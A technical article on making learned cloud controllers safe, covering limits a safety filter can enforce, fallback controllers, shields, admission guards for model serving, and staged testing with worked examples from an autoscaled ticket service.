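|---|---|---|
| Queue rules and job priorities | A job displaces one from another queue, although a setting appears to forbid it | User report, cause not established |
| Quotas and job displacement | A team that borrows quota can displace jobs running within their own quota | Issue report |
| Quotas and real GPUs | The system reports too little quota while GPUs are free | Issue report |
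| Quota settings and job requests | One setting makes the system skip undeclared resources, which changes whether a job gets in | Documented behaviour |
| GPU claims and quotas | The system counts a GPU twice and rejects a job that would fit | Tsai's inference from a design document |
| Time limits and the running model | A 10-second limit takes effect after about 90 seconds | Issue report |
| Job approval and GPU assignment | A job gets approval before it has a GPU | Documented behaviour |
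| Request batching and admission limits | Requests take 386 ms at low load but 460 ms at high load, so a limit set at low load admits too many | Tsai's measurement |

In the last case, the limit would admit 19% more requests than the system can serve, even though whoever set it had measured correctly. Common tools that check one configuration object at a time miss all eight hazards. Tsai's program automatically detects two of them, the skipped resource and the double-counted GPU, both of which can be found with simple arithmetic.

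The evidence is uneven, and some of these cases waste capacity without endangering anything. They also don't refute the idea that people can list harmful actions in advance, since each is now on a list that operators can check. But an engineer who studied one controller alone would probably have missed them, because no single command is wrong. Including every layer in the STPA diagram would give a better chance of finding them, though Tsai did not test this. The list also has to be updated, because the underlying software gains a new mechanism every release or two.

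### What remains for monitoring

A filter cannot enforce some requirements by blocking a single action. The ticket service's SLO is an example, because it is a percentile over all requests. No single slow request violates it, and the percentile can only be estimated. Tsai distinguishes such requirements from those that a finite series of events can violate irreversibly. Rejecting a request from a customer with a reserved place is an irreversible violation, so a check just before the rejection can prevent it.

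Tsai also tested how well a timing model could predict, from a configuration and its measured service time, whether the most important requests would meet their deadlines. The test covered 1,320 combinations of configuration and deadline, all under overload. Of the combinations the model accepted, 96.9% met the target, but among the contested cases near full capacity, only about 17% of the accepted ones did. Using a pessimistic service time instead of a typical one eliminated the false approvals in this test, but it also reduced the share of good combinations the model accepted from 97.5% to 81%.

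Predictions were therefore least reliable near full capacity, and a learned controller pushes a service toward full capacity when it removes idle capacity. The operator has to keep measuring whether the service meets its SLO and checking the assumptions behind each recorded condition. For the replica table, those assumptions include how many requests each replica can serve (100 per second), how long a new replica takes to start, and how fast load can rise.

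## Writing limits that a safety filter can enforce

To enforce a list of harmful actions, a safety filter has to be able to check each proposed action against it. Each entry must therefore be a rule about values the filter can read or has stored when it makes the check. For example, "don't remove too many replicas" needs a specific threshold, such as "keep at least one replica for every 80 requests per second."

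### Six kinds of limit

For the ticket service, the harms turn into six kinds of limit.

| Harm | Limit | What the filter has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The controller orders −1 or 500 replicas | Fixed range: 2 to 20 replicas | Nothing |
| Too few replicas remain for the load | State-dependent floor | The load and what each replica can serve |
| The controller makes several cuts based on one stale reading | Step limit: at most two replicas fewer within any five minutes | Recent replica counts |
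| Restarts cost more than the new settings gain | Minimum interval: one such restart a week | The time of the last one |
| A database move slows the service for hours | Required approval | A named person's answer |
| The controller deletes the database | Removal of the command from its interface | Nothing |

A limit that needs less information has fewer ways to fail. If the controller's credentials don't allow it to delete the database, a faulty measurement can't enable the deletion. Removing the permission is therefore the best choice for any action the controller never needs to take.

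Because small cuts add up, a step limit should cover a period. If $n$ is the number of replicas, $T$ the period and $s$ the largest permitted drop, the filter requires

$$n_{\text{new}} \ge \max_{\text{last } T} n - s.$$

If the filter allows a drop of at most two replicas per five-minute period, a controller that starts with 10 can go to 8 in one step or two, but no lower until five minutes have passed. The period also has to be longer than the telemetry delay.

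The minimum interval between changes should be long enough for the gains from each change to exceed the losses it causes. The restart described earlier lost 36,000 requests and then gained 600 an hour. Restarting daily would therefore lose a net 21,600 requests a day, while restarting weekly would gain a net 64,800 a week.

Human approval suits rare, slow actions. If nobody answers a request, the filter has to treat it as refused. An approval should name the exact command and expire, because the system changes while people decide. Permission given at 9:30 to remove three replicas should not still be valid when a popular sale opens at 10:00.

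Limits on removing replicas can do harm if they also apply to adding them. If the load doubles to 1,200 requests per second, the floor rises to 15 replicas, but a service that may add only two every five minutes needs ten minutes to go from 10 to 15. Limits can also conflict, so the designer has to rank them in advance. For the ticket service, the floor should override the step limit and the minimum interval, and the hardware maximum overrides the floor.

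### A floor that follows the load

Suppose the operator wants to use at most 80% of each replica's capacity of 100 requests per second. At a load of $L$, the floor is

$$n_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{L}{100 \times 0.8} \right\rceil.$$

This gives 8 replicas at the peak of 600 requests per second and 3 at the nighttime rate of 200. If the controller proposes 5 at peak, the filter raises it to 8, but at night it allows 5. A fixed floor would have to be 8 to protect the peak, which would waste 5 replicas at night, or 40 replica-hours over an eight-hour night.

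The 20% margin protects a large service better than a small one. At peak, the service can lose one of its 8 replicas and still serve 700 requests per second. At night, when the load is 200 requests per second, losing one of three replicas leaves just enough capacity for that load, so any queue that forms will not clear. For the service to survive one failed machine at any hour, the limit would have to require at least four replicas at a load of 200.

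Not every limit has a formula like this. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on a controller that divides a mobile network's radio capacity among services, distinguishes the two kinds. If three services request 50%, 40% and 30% of the capacity, a rule can scale the shares down to 42%, 33% and 25%. A limit on delay is harder to enforce because delay depends on how radio conditions develop after the decision, so no fixed calculation can turn a bad allocation into a good one. For those limits, the filter reuses a decision it has already verified.

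### When the load reading is wrong

With the false reading of 250 requests per second from the earlier example, the formula gives a floor of 4. The filter then approves 5 replicas, although the true load of 600 needs 8. The floor's accuracy depends on the reading, so the designer has to decide how the filter handles each kind of bad reading.

- **Too low:** the filter can compare two independent counts, such as arrivals at the load balancer and requests logged by the replicas, and use the higher.
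- **Too old:** it can add the most the load could have grown since the measurement. The two-minute-old reading of 600 described earlier then counts as 720 and requires 9 replicas.
- **Missing:** it can forbid cuts until readings return.
- **Too high:** a false reading of 6,000 would raise the floor to 75 replicas, but the fixed maximum stops the order at 20. The operator pays for idle machines, and users notice nothing.

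The step limit is a backup, since it doesn't depend on the load. With the false reading of 250, the controller can go from 10 replicas to 8 immediately, to 6 after five minutes and to 5 only after ten. That gives an engineer some chance to get an alert on response times or queue length before the service falls behind.

The figure of 100 requests per second per replica can also be wrong. If a new release lowers a replica's actual capacity to 80, 8 replicas can serve 640 requests per second, just above the load. That leaves little margin for anything else, so the operator should remeasure replica capacity after every release.

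### Promises about single requests and about percentiles

A filter can check every order against a floor, but it can't enforce a percentile such as the ticket service's SLO that way. Tsai built a guard around this distinction for a server that runs AI models. Some customers have paid for assured service, while others get whatever capacity remains. A learned program decides which requests to admit. Three promises to the assured customers concern individual requests:

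- **Admission:** in every one-second window, the server admits the first $B$ assured requests, whatever the learned program proposes.
- **Service:** every request admitted under that promise finishes by its deadline.
- **Dropping:** the server drops a request only if it can no longer meet its deadline.

Tsai leaves the 95th percentile of response times to estimates and monitoring.

The dropping rule shows that an estimate has to err in the right direction. The guard drops a request only if the time left is less than a low estimate of the processing time, 236 milliseconds in the tests. As long as the estimate is a lower bound, the guard never drops a request that could have finished in time. It does keep some that can't, such as a request with 300 milliseconds left that turns out to need 386. Catching all of those would take a high estimate, which would also drop requests that might have finished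 in time. Similarly, the ticket service's floor should use a high estimate of the load and a low estimate of what each replica can serve.

Tsai's guard relies mainly on two old scheduling ideas. It reserves places that other customers' requests can never take, and it serves assured requests first whenever one of the server's four slots becomes free. It uses an authenticated identity to identify each customer before the learned program runs. The program can suggest which requests to admit and in what order, but it cannot change a customer's class or the server's capacity.

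The main test ran a language model on two V100 graphics processors. Tsai distorted the learned program's predictions of response time to four degrees and ran each setting ten times. With the guard, none of the 2,880 assured requests in the 40 runs missed its deadline, while 86% to 94% did without it. Accurate predictions didn't help the unguarded server, which never rejected assured requests and became overloaded.

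Any guard looks good compared with no protection, and Tsai also tested simpler ones. A fixed cap for each class of customer worked as well as the full guard, but under a single cap for everyone, 75% of assured requests missed their deadlines because the other customers used up the places. In another test, keeping the same admissions but serving requests in order of arrival led to a 71% miss rate. The protection therefore came from reserving capacity and serving assured requests first, which an operator can do without a sophisticated guard. It also made service worse for the other customers, and about 98% of their requests were late in one run with the guard.

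The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The hardware can serve at least the reserved number of requests.
- No request takes longer than a known maximum.
- Unfinished assured requests don't pile up from one window to the next.
- The guard and the contract start their one-second windows at the same moment.
- The customer's identity is authentic.
- The learned program cannot reduce capacity or move work between machines.

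Under these conditions, the longest possible time for an assured request is

$$T \le s_{\max}\left(1 + \left\lceil \frac{B}{C} \right\rceil\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the maximum processing time and $C$ the number of slots. A request waits at most one full processing time for a slot, and the reserved requests then run in batches of $C$. With a maximum of 660 milliseconds and four slots, reserving four places gives a bound of 1,320 milliseconds.

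The 40 runs reserved six places, for which the bound is 1,980 milliseconds, longer than the 1,820-millisecond deadline. The runs succeeded, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they would. With ten runs per setting, all without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%. The 660-millisecond ceiling was also measured, and Tsai does not claim to have proved it.

Tsai also deliberately violated the conditions. When the reservation exceeded the hardware's capacity by about a fifth, 69% of assured requests were late. A setting that cut the server's throughput by 62% left only 3 of 120 requests on time. Counting requests also failed when their sizes differed, because a few long requests occupied the slots and 62% of the admitted assured requests missed their deadlines. A limit should count the resource that runs out. If a group booking takes ten times as much work as a single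 ticket, a floor based on requests per second will be too low on a day with many groups.

### What to do after a violation

Blocking one bad proposal leaves the policy that produced it in control. Saxena and colleagues list four further responses, which would apply to the ticket service roughly as follows.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Early signs of trouble | Traffic no longer resembles the training data |
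| Replace the policy | Illegal values or repeated poor decisions | The third proposal below the floor in ten minutes |
| Retrain | The data the policy learned from are out of date | A new release has changed how replicas behave |
| Shed work | No available policy can cope | The load reaches 2,500 with at most 20 replicas |

Saxena and colleagues use reporting only for loose limits that give early warning. Most traditional policies can replace the learned policy immediately because they need little history. Retraining happens offline and needs safeguards against malicious programs that could trigger it repeatedly.

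Shedding work is drastic, but it is the only other response that takes effect immediately. At 80% of capacity, 20 replicas can serve 1,600 requests per second. If 2,500 arrive each second, the service has to reject 900 of them, whichever controller it uses.

Saxena and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits where nobody knows the right value and tightening them as experience accumulates. That is reasonable for limits that cover fairness between programs or the cost of running the policy. The operator should start with the strictest version of a limit that prevents permanent loss.

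### Fallback controllers

Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues showed in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (2019) how a fallback controller can protect a system while a learner trains on it. Their learner assigned each request to one of ten simulated servers and chose how long to wait before sending a duplicate to another. Duplicates help when one server is slow but add load, so a waiting time that works when traffic is light can overwhelm the servers when traffic is heavy.

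When the longest queue passed 100 requests, a simple fallback rule took over and sent each request to the shortest queue. The rule isn't especially efficient, but it drains the queues from any starting point as long as the total load is within the servers' capacity. The researchers changed the workload suddenly three times, once by doubling the request rate, and each time the learned policy drove a queue past the limit. The system collapsed without the fallback, but with it every queue stayed below 300 requests and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds while the learner adapted.

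The learner also received a penalty for every moment the fallback was in control. Early in training, the learner's policy is nearly random and the fallback does better, so without the penalty the learner would learn to break the limit quickly and let the fallback earn the reward.

Mao and colleagues proved that forbidding a set of states does not change the best policy if that policy would never have entered them. A limit of 100 waiting requests therefore does not reduce long-run performance if the best load-balancing policy never lets the queue grow longer than that, but otherwise it rules that policy out.

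*How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) followed this up, again in simulation, with workloads recorded from a production web service. Its safeguard switched duplicates off when any queue passed 50 requests and returned control to the learner only when all queues were below 3. Without the safeguard, response times during exploration were up to ten times worse, and some learners never learned at all. Once queues were long enough, every request waited past the longest timeout and produced a duplicate, which made the queues even longer. Only switching duplicates off could end this, but the queues kept reaching lengths the learner had never seen, so it never had enough practice at any one length to learn to do that.

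Both safeguards respond to the state of the system, so they act only after a queue has grown. That is enough for load balancing, where the next request can go elsewhere. Removed replicas take minutes to replace, so the ticket service needs to check each scaling command against the replica floor before carrying it out, with the queue limit as a backup. A fallback controller cannot restore a deleted database, so deletion needs a different safeguard.

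A fallback should also not be vulnerable to the fault that triggered it. If the learned controller fails because the load reading is false, switching to the Kubernetes rule may not help much, because that rule also scales on measurements. A fallback such as "run 10 replicas until an engineer responds" needs no measurements, but it protects the service only while those replicas can handle the load.

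### Letting the learner adjust only the weights

An operator can avoid many limits by giving the controller less to decide. Kubernetes and similar systems place a job in two steps. Hard filters first remove every machine that cannot take it, for lack of memory or because it is in the wrong region. Scoring functions then rank the rest, and the job goes to the machine with the highest weighted sum

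$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, f_k(\text{machine}).$$

One function might favour busy machines, to pack jobs tightly, and another might favour machines that already hold the job's data. Operators usually weight them all equally. In *Learning to Score*, Asenov, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a learner to choose the weights $w_k$ for eight such functions and left the hard filters unchanged. In a detailed simulation of clusters that run small programs on demand, the learned weights improved performance by 33% on average over fixed weights and by 12% over the best other tuning method.

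Whatever the weights, the hard filters keep a job off any machine without room for it. But weights can still do harm if the hard filters are incomplete. A large weight favoring busy machines could place all 10 ticket replicas on one machine, and its failure would then stop all sales. To prevent this, the operator would have to add a hard rule that spreads the replicas across machines.

During training, Asenov and colleagues' learner tries several sets of weights and receives a reward only for the best. A very poor set does not reduce that reward, which encourages exploration and is harmless in a simulator. On a live cluster, every poor set would affect users, so the operator should search in simulation and deploy only the result.

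### Whether filters spoil learning

Engineers often object that a filter prevents the learned controllers they build from learning well. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* explains how this can happen. Suppose the controller proposes 3, 4 or 5 replicas at peak and the filter raises each to 8. All three proposals produce the same result, so the controller can't tell which was closest to acceptable or in which direction to improve.

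The same paper tests this on a cart that balances a pole. The fallback steers the cart to the centre of the track, while the task is to hold it 10 or 20 centimetres to one side. With an ordinary filter, the learner at first needed fewer corrections, but progress stopped after about 20,000 steps and the filter kept intervening. The proposed remedy blends the two actions,

$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}},$$

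and raises $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1 as the system approaches its safety limit. On a simulated drone, blending earned a return of 741, against 17.5 with a filter that switched abruptly, and it had no violations where the switching filter averaged 50. The advantage wasn't universal. The switching filter did slightly better at regulating blood glucose, and on a four-legged robot the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Blending also needs actions with a midpoint, and there is none between keeping a database and deleting it.

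Other experiments suggest that how the designer trains the learner matters more than the filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. They filtered every action during training, started each flight from a safe position, and subtracted a penalty from the reward proportional to the square of each correction. In the ticket example, a proposal of 5 would lose 9 points and a proposal of 3 would lose 25, so the learner would again receive different rewards for them.

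With the filter, 0.22% of training steps broke a limit, compared with 67% to 83% without it. In the final test, with the filter on, the return was up to 7.3% higher than for a drone trained without a filter or penalties, and 2.0% higher than for the best drone trained with penalties for violations. The filter had to plan ahead, so each training step took about five times as long, but the learner needed fewer steps.

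Some of the drone policies came to depend on the filter. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched it off, one policy's return fell from 214 to 31, and the return of another, trained with a smaller penalty, fell from 213 to 11. The average return of a third policy, trained with a penalty ten times larger than the first's, didn't fall, but the drone still broke its limits. If the filter on a live system crashes, the fallback controller should therefore take over, because passing the learned controller's commands straight through would run a policy in conditions it has never trained for.

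*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with a perfect filter in place, the best policy performs exactly as well as the best safe policy. A perfect filter changes an action only if it would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. Every safe policy is therefore still available to the learner, and the learner gains nothing by proposing unsafe actions because the filter replaces them with safe ones.

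The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, training starts in a safe state, the system's behaviour doesn't change over time, rewards are bounded, and the same filter stays on after training. In tests with a simulated car, a filter that checked each action by simulating an escape route allowed no violations in five runs per task. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. With either filter, returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

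A cloud service meets few of these conditions. Its behaviour changes with every release, and its floor is only a rough estimate of what is safe. If 7 replicas would in fact be safe at peak, a floor of 8 keeps one unnecessary replica running at every peak, however long the controller trains. The theorem also covers only the performance that learning eventually reaches, not how long it takes to get there. It does show that a filter need not make the final policy worse. Any lasting loss has to come from imperfections in the filter, a changing system or the learning method.

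### The cost of an overcautious filter

With a margin of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the ticket service's floor at peak rises from 8 replicas to 10. The Kubernetes rule with its 60% target also gives 10. The operator would then take on the risks of a learned controller and save nothing at peak. Before deploying a filter, the operator should calculate how much of the expected saving remains under the limits.

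A safety filter's caution often comes from uncertainty about where the real boundary is. Schoellig and colleagues note that filters based on control barrier functions, a common type, generally cover only part of the true safe set. They therefore block some harmless actions. Filters that plan a few steps ahead don't need to construct a large safe set in advance, but they need more computing time for each decision.

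Limits that allow a small risk are hard to enforce for a different reason. A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a bad state, however unlikely, and may block nearly everything. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. The same argument applies to the ticket service. Suppose each day is equally likely to be busy or quiet, a certain shortcut always causes an outage, and the operator accepts an outage on at most half of all days. A controller that takes the shortcut only on busy days stays within the limit, as does one that takes it only on quiet days. But the shield's decision depends only on the current day. If it allows the shortcut on both kinds of day, a controller that always takes it causes an outage every day.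 The shield therefore has to forbid the shortcut on one kind of day, which interferes with a controller that was within the limit.

Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on what came before. The ticket service is allowed 21,600 slow requests an hour. A cut that risks 5,000 of them is acceptable at the start of the hour but not after 20,000 have occurred. A filter that enforces this allowance must record how much of it the controller has used. Heck and colleagues also built shields from logs of past decisions. These shields become more permissive as the log grows and keep their guarantee throughout, but a permissive shield can need a very large log.

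### Switching back and forth at the boundary

A filter can also cause the instability it is supposed to prevent. At 640 requests per second the ticket service's floor is 8 replicas, and at 641 it is 9. Suppose the load alternates between 630 and 650 every 30 seconds while the controller keeps outputting 7. The filter raises this to 8, then 9, then 8 again, so it changes the replica count 2,880 times a day. If a replica takes 60 seconds to start, the filter removes the ninth before it can serve a request.

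The usual remedy is a gap between the condition for intervening and the condition for stopping, as with Hamadanian and colleagues' thresholds of 50 and 3. The ticket service could raise its floor immediately but lower it only after the load has stayed down for five minutes, which would keep it at 9 replicas in this case. A wide gap keeps the fallback in control for longer, so the learner gets less practice.

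The controller can cause the same problem by repeatedly pushing against a limit. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make a system oscillate at the edge of its safe set or get stuck there. Their shield checks several steps ahead and, if it predicts danger, uses a model to choose the safe action with the best predicted outcome. In small grid worlds, even checking a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best route. Training can also help. Drones that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections changed their commands up to 75% less sharply than drones trained without either.

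## Testing the controller and the filter before release

An operator can test a learned controller and its filter in four stages, ordered by increasing risk to users: replaying recorded load, injecting faults, running the controller beside the live system without letting it act, and releasing it to a small share of the service. At every stage, the operator should also run the best rule-based alternative on the same load, because a result means little without that comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide that covers scheduling for software agents, advises setting the pass mark before comparing policies.

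### Four measures, reported separately

At each stage, testers should report SLO violations, filter interventions, recovery time after a disturbance, and cost, because a single average can hide a failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives an example in which a network controller that carries 115 megabits per second misses its delay target for urgent traffic, while one that carries only 98 meets it. A weighted score can also mislead. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight on reconfigurations from 0.01 to 0.30, a simple threshold controller's lead over a learned autoscaler grew from 99 to 487 cost units, although neither controller had changed.

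The number of filter interventions is hard to interpret alone. A low number can mean that the policy is good or the filter is reading a false load figure, and a high number can mean that the policy is bad or the filter is too strict. An operator can tell which explanation is right by checking a sample of blocked and approved actions by hand.

A controller can also avoid violations without being useful, for instance by running 20 replicas all day. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose an acceptance test for learned controllers that suppliers deliver as sealed programs. A run fails if the controller breaks a safety limit or doesn't achieve its task. For the ticket service, the task might be to meet the SLO with fewer replica-hours than the rule uses.

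### Replaying recorded load

Replaying recorded traffic takes little effort and harms nobody. It can reveal replica cuts that cause a queue to build up, oscillation, illegal values, and a filter so strict that it eliminates the savings. The recording should come from a later period than the training data, because otherwise the policy may do well only on traffic it has already seen. The simulator also needs testing on cases with known answers. For example, at a steady 600 requests per second, the Kubernetes rule with a 60% target must settle at 10 replicas.

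Replay gives wrong predictions when the recording depends on the controller that was running at the time. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in video streaming, where an algorithm picks the picture quality for each few seconds of video. A conventional replay simulator predicted that video would stall 1.34 times as often under a retuned algorithm as under a rival, but with real viewers it stalled only 0.7 times as often. The simulator had replayed the recorded download speeds as if they depended only on the network, but they also depended on the quality requested by the algorithm running during the recording.

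The ticket service's operator should replay customers' first requests, which the controller mostly doesn't influence, and have the simulator calculate queues, response times and retries. Customers whom the service turned away may be missing from the log. Replay also can't show failures that never occurred in the recorded period.

The release should stop if the learned controller proposes any action that would destroy data. It should also stop if the controller causes more SLO violations than the rule-based controller on the same load, unless the operator agreed to that trade-off beforehand.

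### Injecting faults

In the next stage, the tester repeats the replay with deliberate faults: late, missing or false telemetry, a stalled controller, a lost command, and a failed machine. SOL's tests showed how much harm can result when a single check is missing. Each fault needs testing at several levels of severity. In Khilji and colleagues' simulations, the threshold autoscaler coped with telemetry up to 2 seconds late but failed at delays of 5 seconds or more, so a test at only one delay could have made it look either reliable or unreliable. GS and colleagues test a grid of noise levels in the controller's readings and actions to map the conditions in which the policy is reliable enough to run.

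The filter needs its own test because a well-behaved controller rarely triggers it. *HELIOS* (2026) places services across several clouds using policies written by a language model. It sets the right standard because its filter's guarantees hold for every policy, including hostile ones and ones that crash. For example, before the policy ranks the options for a premium service, the filter removes cheap machines that the provider may reclaim, so the policy cannot select them. The ticket service's tester can replace the learned controller with three programs in turn: one that always requests two replicas, one that sends random numbers and one that never responds. The tester should also kill the filter and confirm that the fallback controller takes over.

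The release should be stopped if the filter lets through even one forbidden action, or if a service stays overloaded after the fault has ended. Passing the tests shows only that the system can handle the faults the testers thought to inject.

### Running beside the live system

In shadow mode, the learned controller reads live telemetry and logs what it would have done, while the existing controller stays in charge. This exposes missing measurements, slow decisions and traffic unlike the training data. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software updates for robots this way. Isolated tests found 60% of the faults detected before activation, and shadow mode found the other 40%. The faults found in shadow mode included every case of unstable retries, which appeared only under live timing. These percentages could be quite different for a cloud service.

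Shadow mode cannot show the effects of the controller's actions, because it never applies them. Suppose the learned controller would go from 10 replicas to 7 in three steps. It proposes removing one, but the live service still has 10, so it proposes the same step at the next decision. The log then contains only repeated first steps, even if each one is sensible. Shadow mode therefore tests single decisions, and the operator still needs the simulator to test sequences.

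The filter can also run in shadow mode, checking the actions of the existing controller. This shows the operator how often the filter would have blocked actions that did no harm, before it can block any. The release should stop if the learned controller proposes an irreversible action, if its decisions arrive too late to use, or if the filter would have intervened far more often than in replay.

### Releasing to a small share

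Only a live release shows how customers, caches and neighbouring services react to the controller. Engineers call a release to a small part of the service a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements for a canary: a way to limit the change to part of the service, a way to evaluate whether the result is good or bad, and a release process that acts on that evaluation.

The controller's share of the load has to be large enough to test its scaling decisions. A tenth of the ticket service's load is 60 requests per second, which needs only one replica, too few to test scaling. With 30%, the controller starts with three replicas and can try a cut to two. Both pools still use the same database, so a controller that overloads it harms users of both pools.

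If the service can't be split, the operator can alternate the two controllers, say by day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this design, called a switchback experiment, as a normal part of running a learned controller in production. A controller that performs badly then affects all users, and a backlog or an empty cache can carry over into the other controller's period.

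ACM Queue's *canary analysis* (2018) describes Google's system for judging canaries, which tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control group. It doesn't check whether either group is healthy. If a bad release has slowed the whole ticket service, the learned controller's share could pass while missing the SLO. The operator should therefore add an absolute limit. A 30% share is allowed 6,480 slow requests an hour, and control could return to the rule automatically once half that allowance is used. The canary should also run through an evening rush and a popular sale, because running it only in quiet hours would test very little.

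### Nine predictions about learned controllers

Khilji and colleagues studied how much the comparison matters, using three well-known learned controllers. DeepRM divides a cluster's resources among jobs, Decima schedules data-processing jobs made up of dependent steps, and an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues sets the size and number of a service's containers. Each came with a simulator and a simple baseline.

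The researchers disturbed each simulation in three ways. They delayed the telemetry, by 10 seconds for DeepRM and the autoscaler. They made the work more uneven, so that a few tasks took far longer than the rest. They also slightly distorted the learned controller's readings to mislead it, while the rival still received accurate readings. Before any disturbed run, they registered nine predictions, one for each combination of controller and disturbance, that the learned policy would degrade more than its rival. Each test used 30 paired runs and a correction for the nine comparisons.

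The table gives the rival's score minus the learned controller's. Lower scores are better, so a positive number means the learned controller performed better. The units differ between controllers.

| Learned controller and rival | Undisturbed | Late telemetry | Uneven work | Distorted readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM and a packing rule (slowdown) | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Decima and fixed shares (completion time) | 3.0% ahead | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |
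| Rossi autoscaler and a threshold rule (cost) | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Rossi autoscaler and a Kubernetes equivalent (cost) | −31.6 | +23.0 | −52.4 | −36.8 |

Seven of the nine predictions were wrong. The two correct ones both concerned the Rossi autoscaler, which was already performing worse than the threshold rule before anyone disturbed it.

A learned controller that beats a broken rival may itself be performing badly, so these seven failures are not necessarily good news for learned controllers. The Rossi autoscaler had a large lead under late telemetry because the threshold rule oscillated, as described earlier. DeepRM's rival, given outdated information, did nothing in 68.6% of steps, and simulating the delay differently cut DeepRM's lead by 63%.

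Against the Kubernetes equivalent, the Rossi autoscaler's lead under delay fell from 965 units to 23, and it lost in the other three conditions. Khilji and colleagues also tried eight settings of the Kubernetes equivalent, and under delay the Rossi autoscaler lost to most of them and never led by more than 62 units.

The Rossi autoscaler's loss doesn't show that rules are better, either. It is one design from 2019, and its designers chose the weights in the cost score on which it lost. Decima beat a stronger scheduling rule in all four conditions, but its result depended on the size of the disturbance. With a quarter of the delay, the fixed shares beat it in 24 of 30 runs. The paper that introduced Decima also reports a 21% improvement on a real cluster, but the released code contains only a simulator and can't reproduce that comparison.

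The study compared average cost and delay in simulators, but it did not measure safety or test a filter. Its scoring also departs from the wording of the predictions, because it counted a prediction as failed whenever the learned controller was still ahead under the disturbance. DeepRM's lead shrank slightly when its readings were distorted, so it degraded more than its rival, yet this case is counted among the seven failures. An operator should record each controller's result with and without the fault, to show both which controller performs better and how much performance each one loses.

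### Benchmarks against well-tuned rules

Learned controllers are still often tested against weak baselines. For example, *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments* (2026) compares its learned autoscaler with a threshold rule that scales up and down immediately, and describes that rule as prone to high oscillation.

In their simulated benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used a more realistic rule, the Kubernetes formula with a 70% target. Under all six load patterns, this rule cost less than every learned controller that kept violations tolerable. Learning helped most under bursty load, where PPO reduced the time spent missing the SLO from 7.5 minutes in a simulated hour to about 3.4, but cost 24% more than the rule. SAC, another learning algorithm, reduced it to about 2 minutes but cost 48% more.

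An operator willing to pay 24% more could instead lower the rule's target from 70% to about 56%, which would add roughly the same capacity without any learning. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that, so part of PPO's advantage may come from the additional replicas rather than better timing. They trained each algorithm five times, and some of the TD3 runs produced a working policy while others produced a useless one. An operator has to test the particular policy that will run, since a good average for the algorithm is little evidence that this policy works.

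The same controller can do better than a Kubernetes scaling rule in one test on a real cluster and worse in another. PBScaler looks for the service causing a slowdown and uses a learned predictor of SLO violations to choose how many replicas to give it. *ScalerEval* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a demonstration web shop with 20 minutes of traffic patterned on Wikipedia's. PBScaler and the Kubernetes rule with a 50% target both had a violation rate of about 3%, but PBScaler used 7% less processor time. On a second shop, the rule with an 80% target matched PBScaler's violation rate and used 8% less processor time.

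*ScaleBench* (Wang, Alam and Ullah, 2026) tested PBScaler on the first of these shops with a similar load and the same 500-millisecond limit. This time 29.5% of requests exceeded the limit, compared with 1.0% under the Kubernetes rule at a 50% target and 4.7% at 80%. PBScaler ran many replicas, but apparently in the wrong places.

Xie also led the work on PBScaler, so the first test benefited from its designers' knowledge. The second team retrained the predictor and ran everything on a cluster with a quarter as many processor cores. Each study covers less than an hour of traffic per controller, and neither isolates the cause of the difference. A published result, good or bad, doesn't replace a test on the operator's own service.

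### How many clean runs are enough

Thirty runs can be enough to compare average costs, but they reveal little about rare failures. If each independent run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

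After 30 clean runs, $p$ could still be 9.5%, or almost one failure in ten. Failures during the test raise the number of runs required. The exact method that GS and colleagues use gives these totals:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs with no failure | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

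The tester has to choose a column before testing starts. Someone who plans 2,995 runs, sees a failure and continues to 4,742 has given the controller two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%. If engineers fix the fault, they have a new controller and the count starts again. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to test without fixing the number of runs in advance. The method keeps an upper bound on the chance of meeting a kind of failure not yet seen, and the bound stays valid even if the tester watches it and stops as soon as it is low enough.

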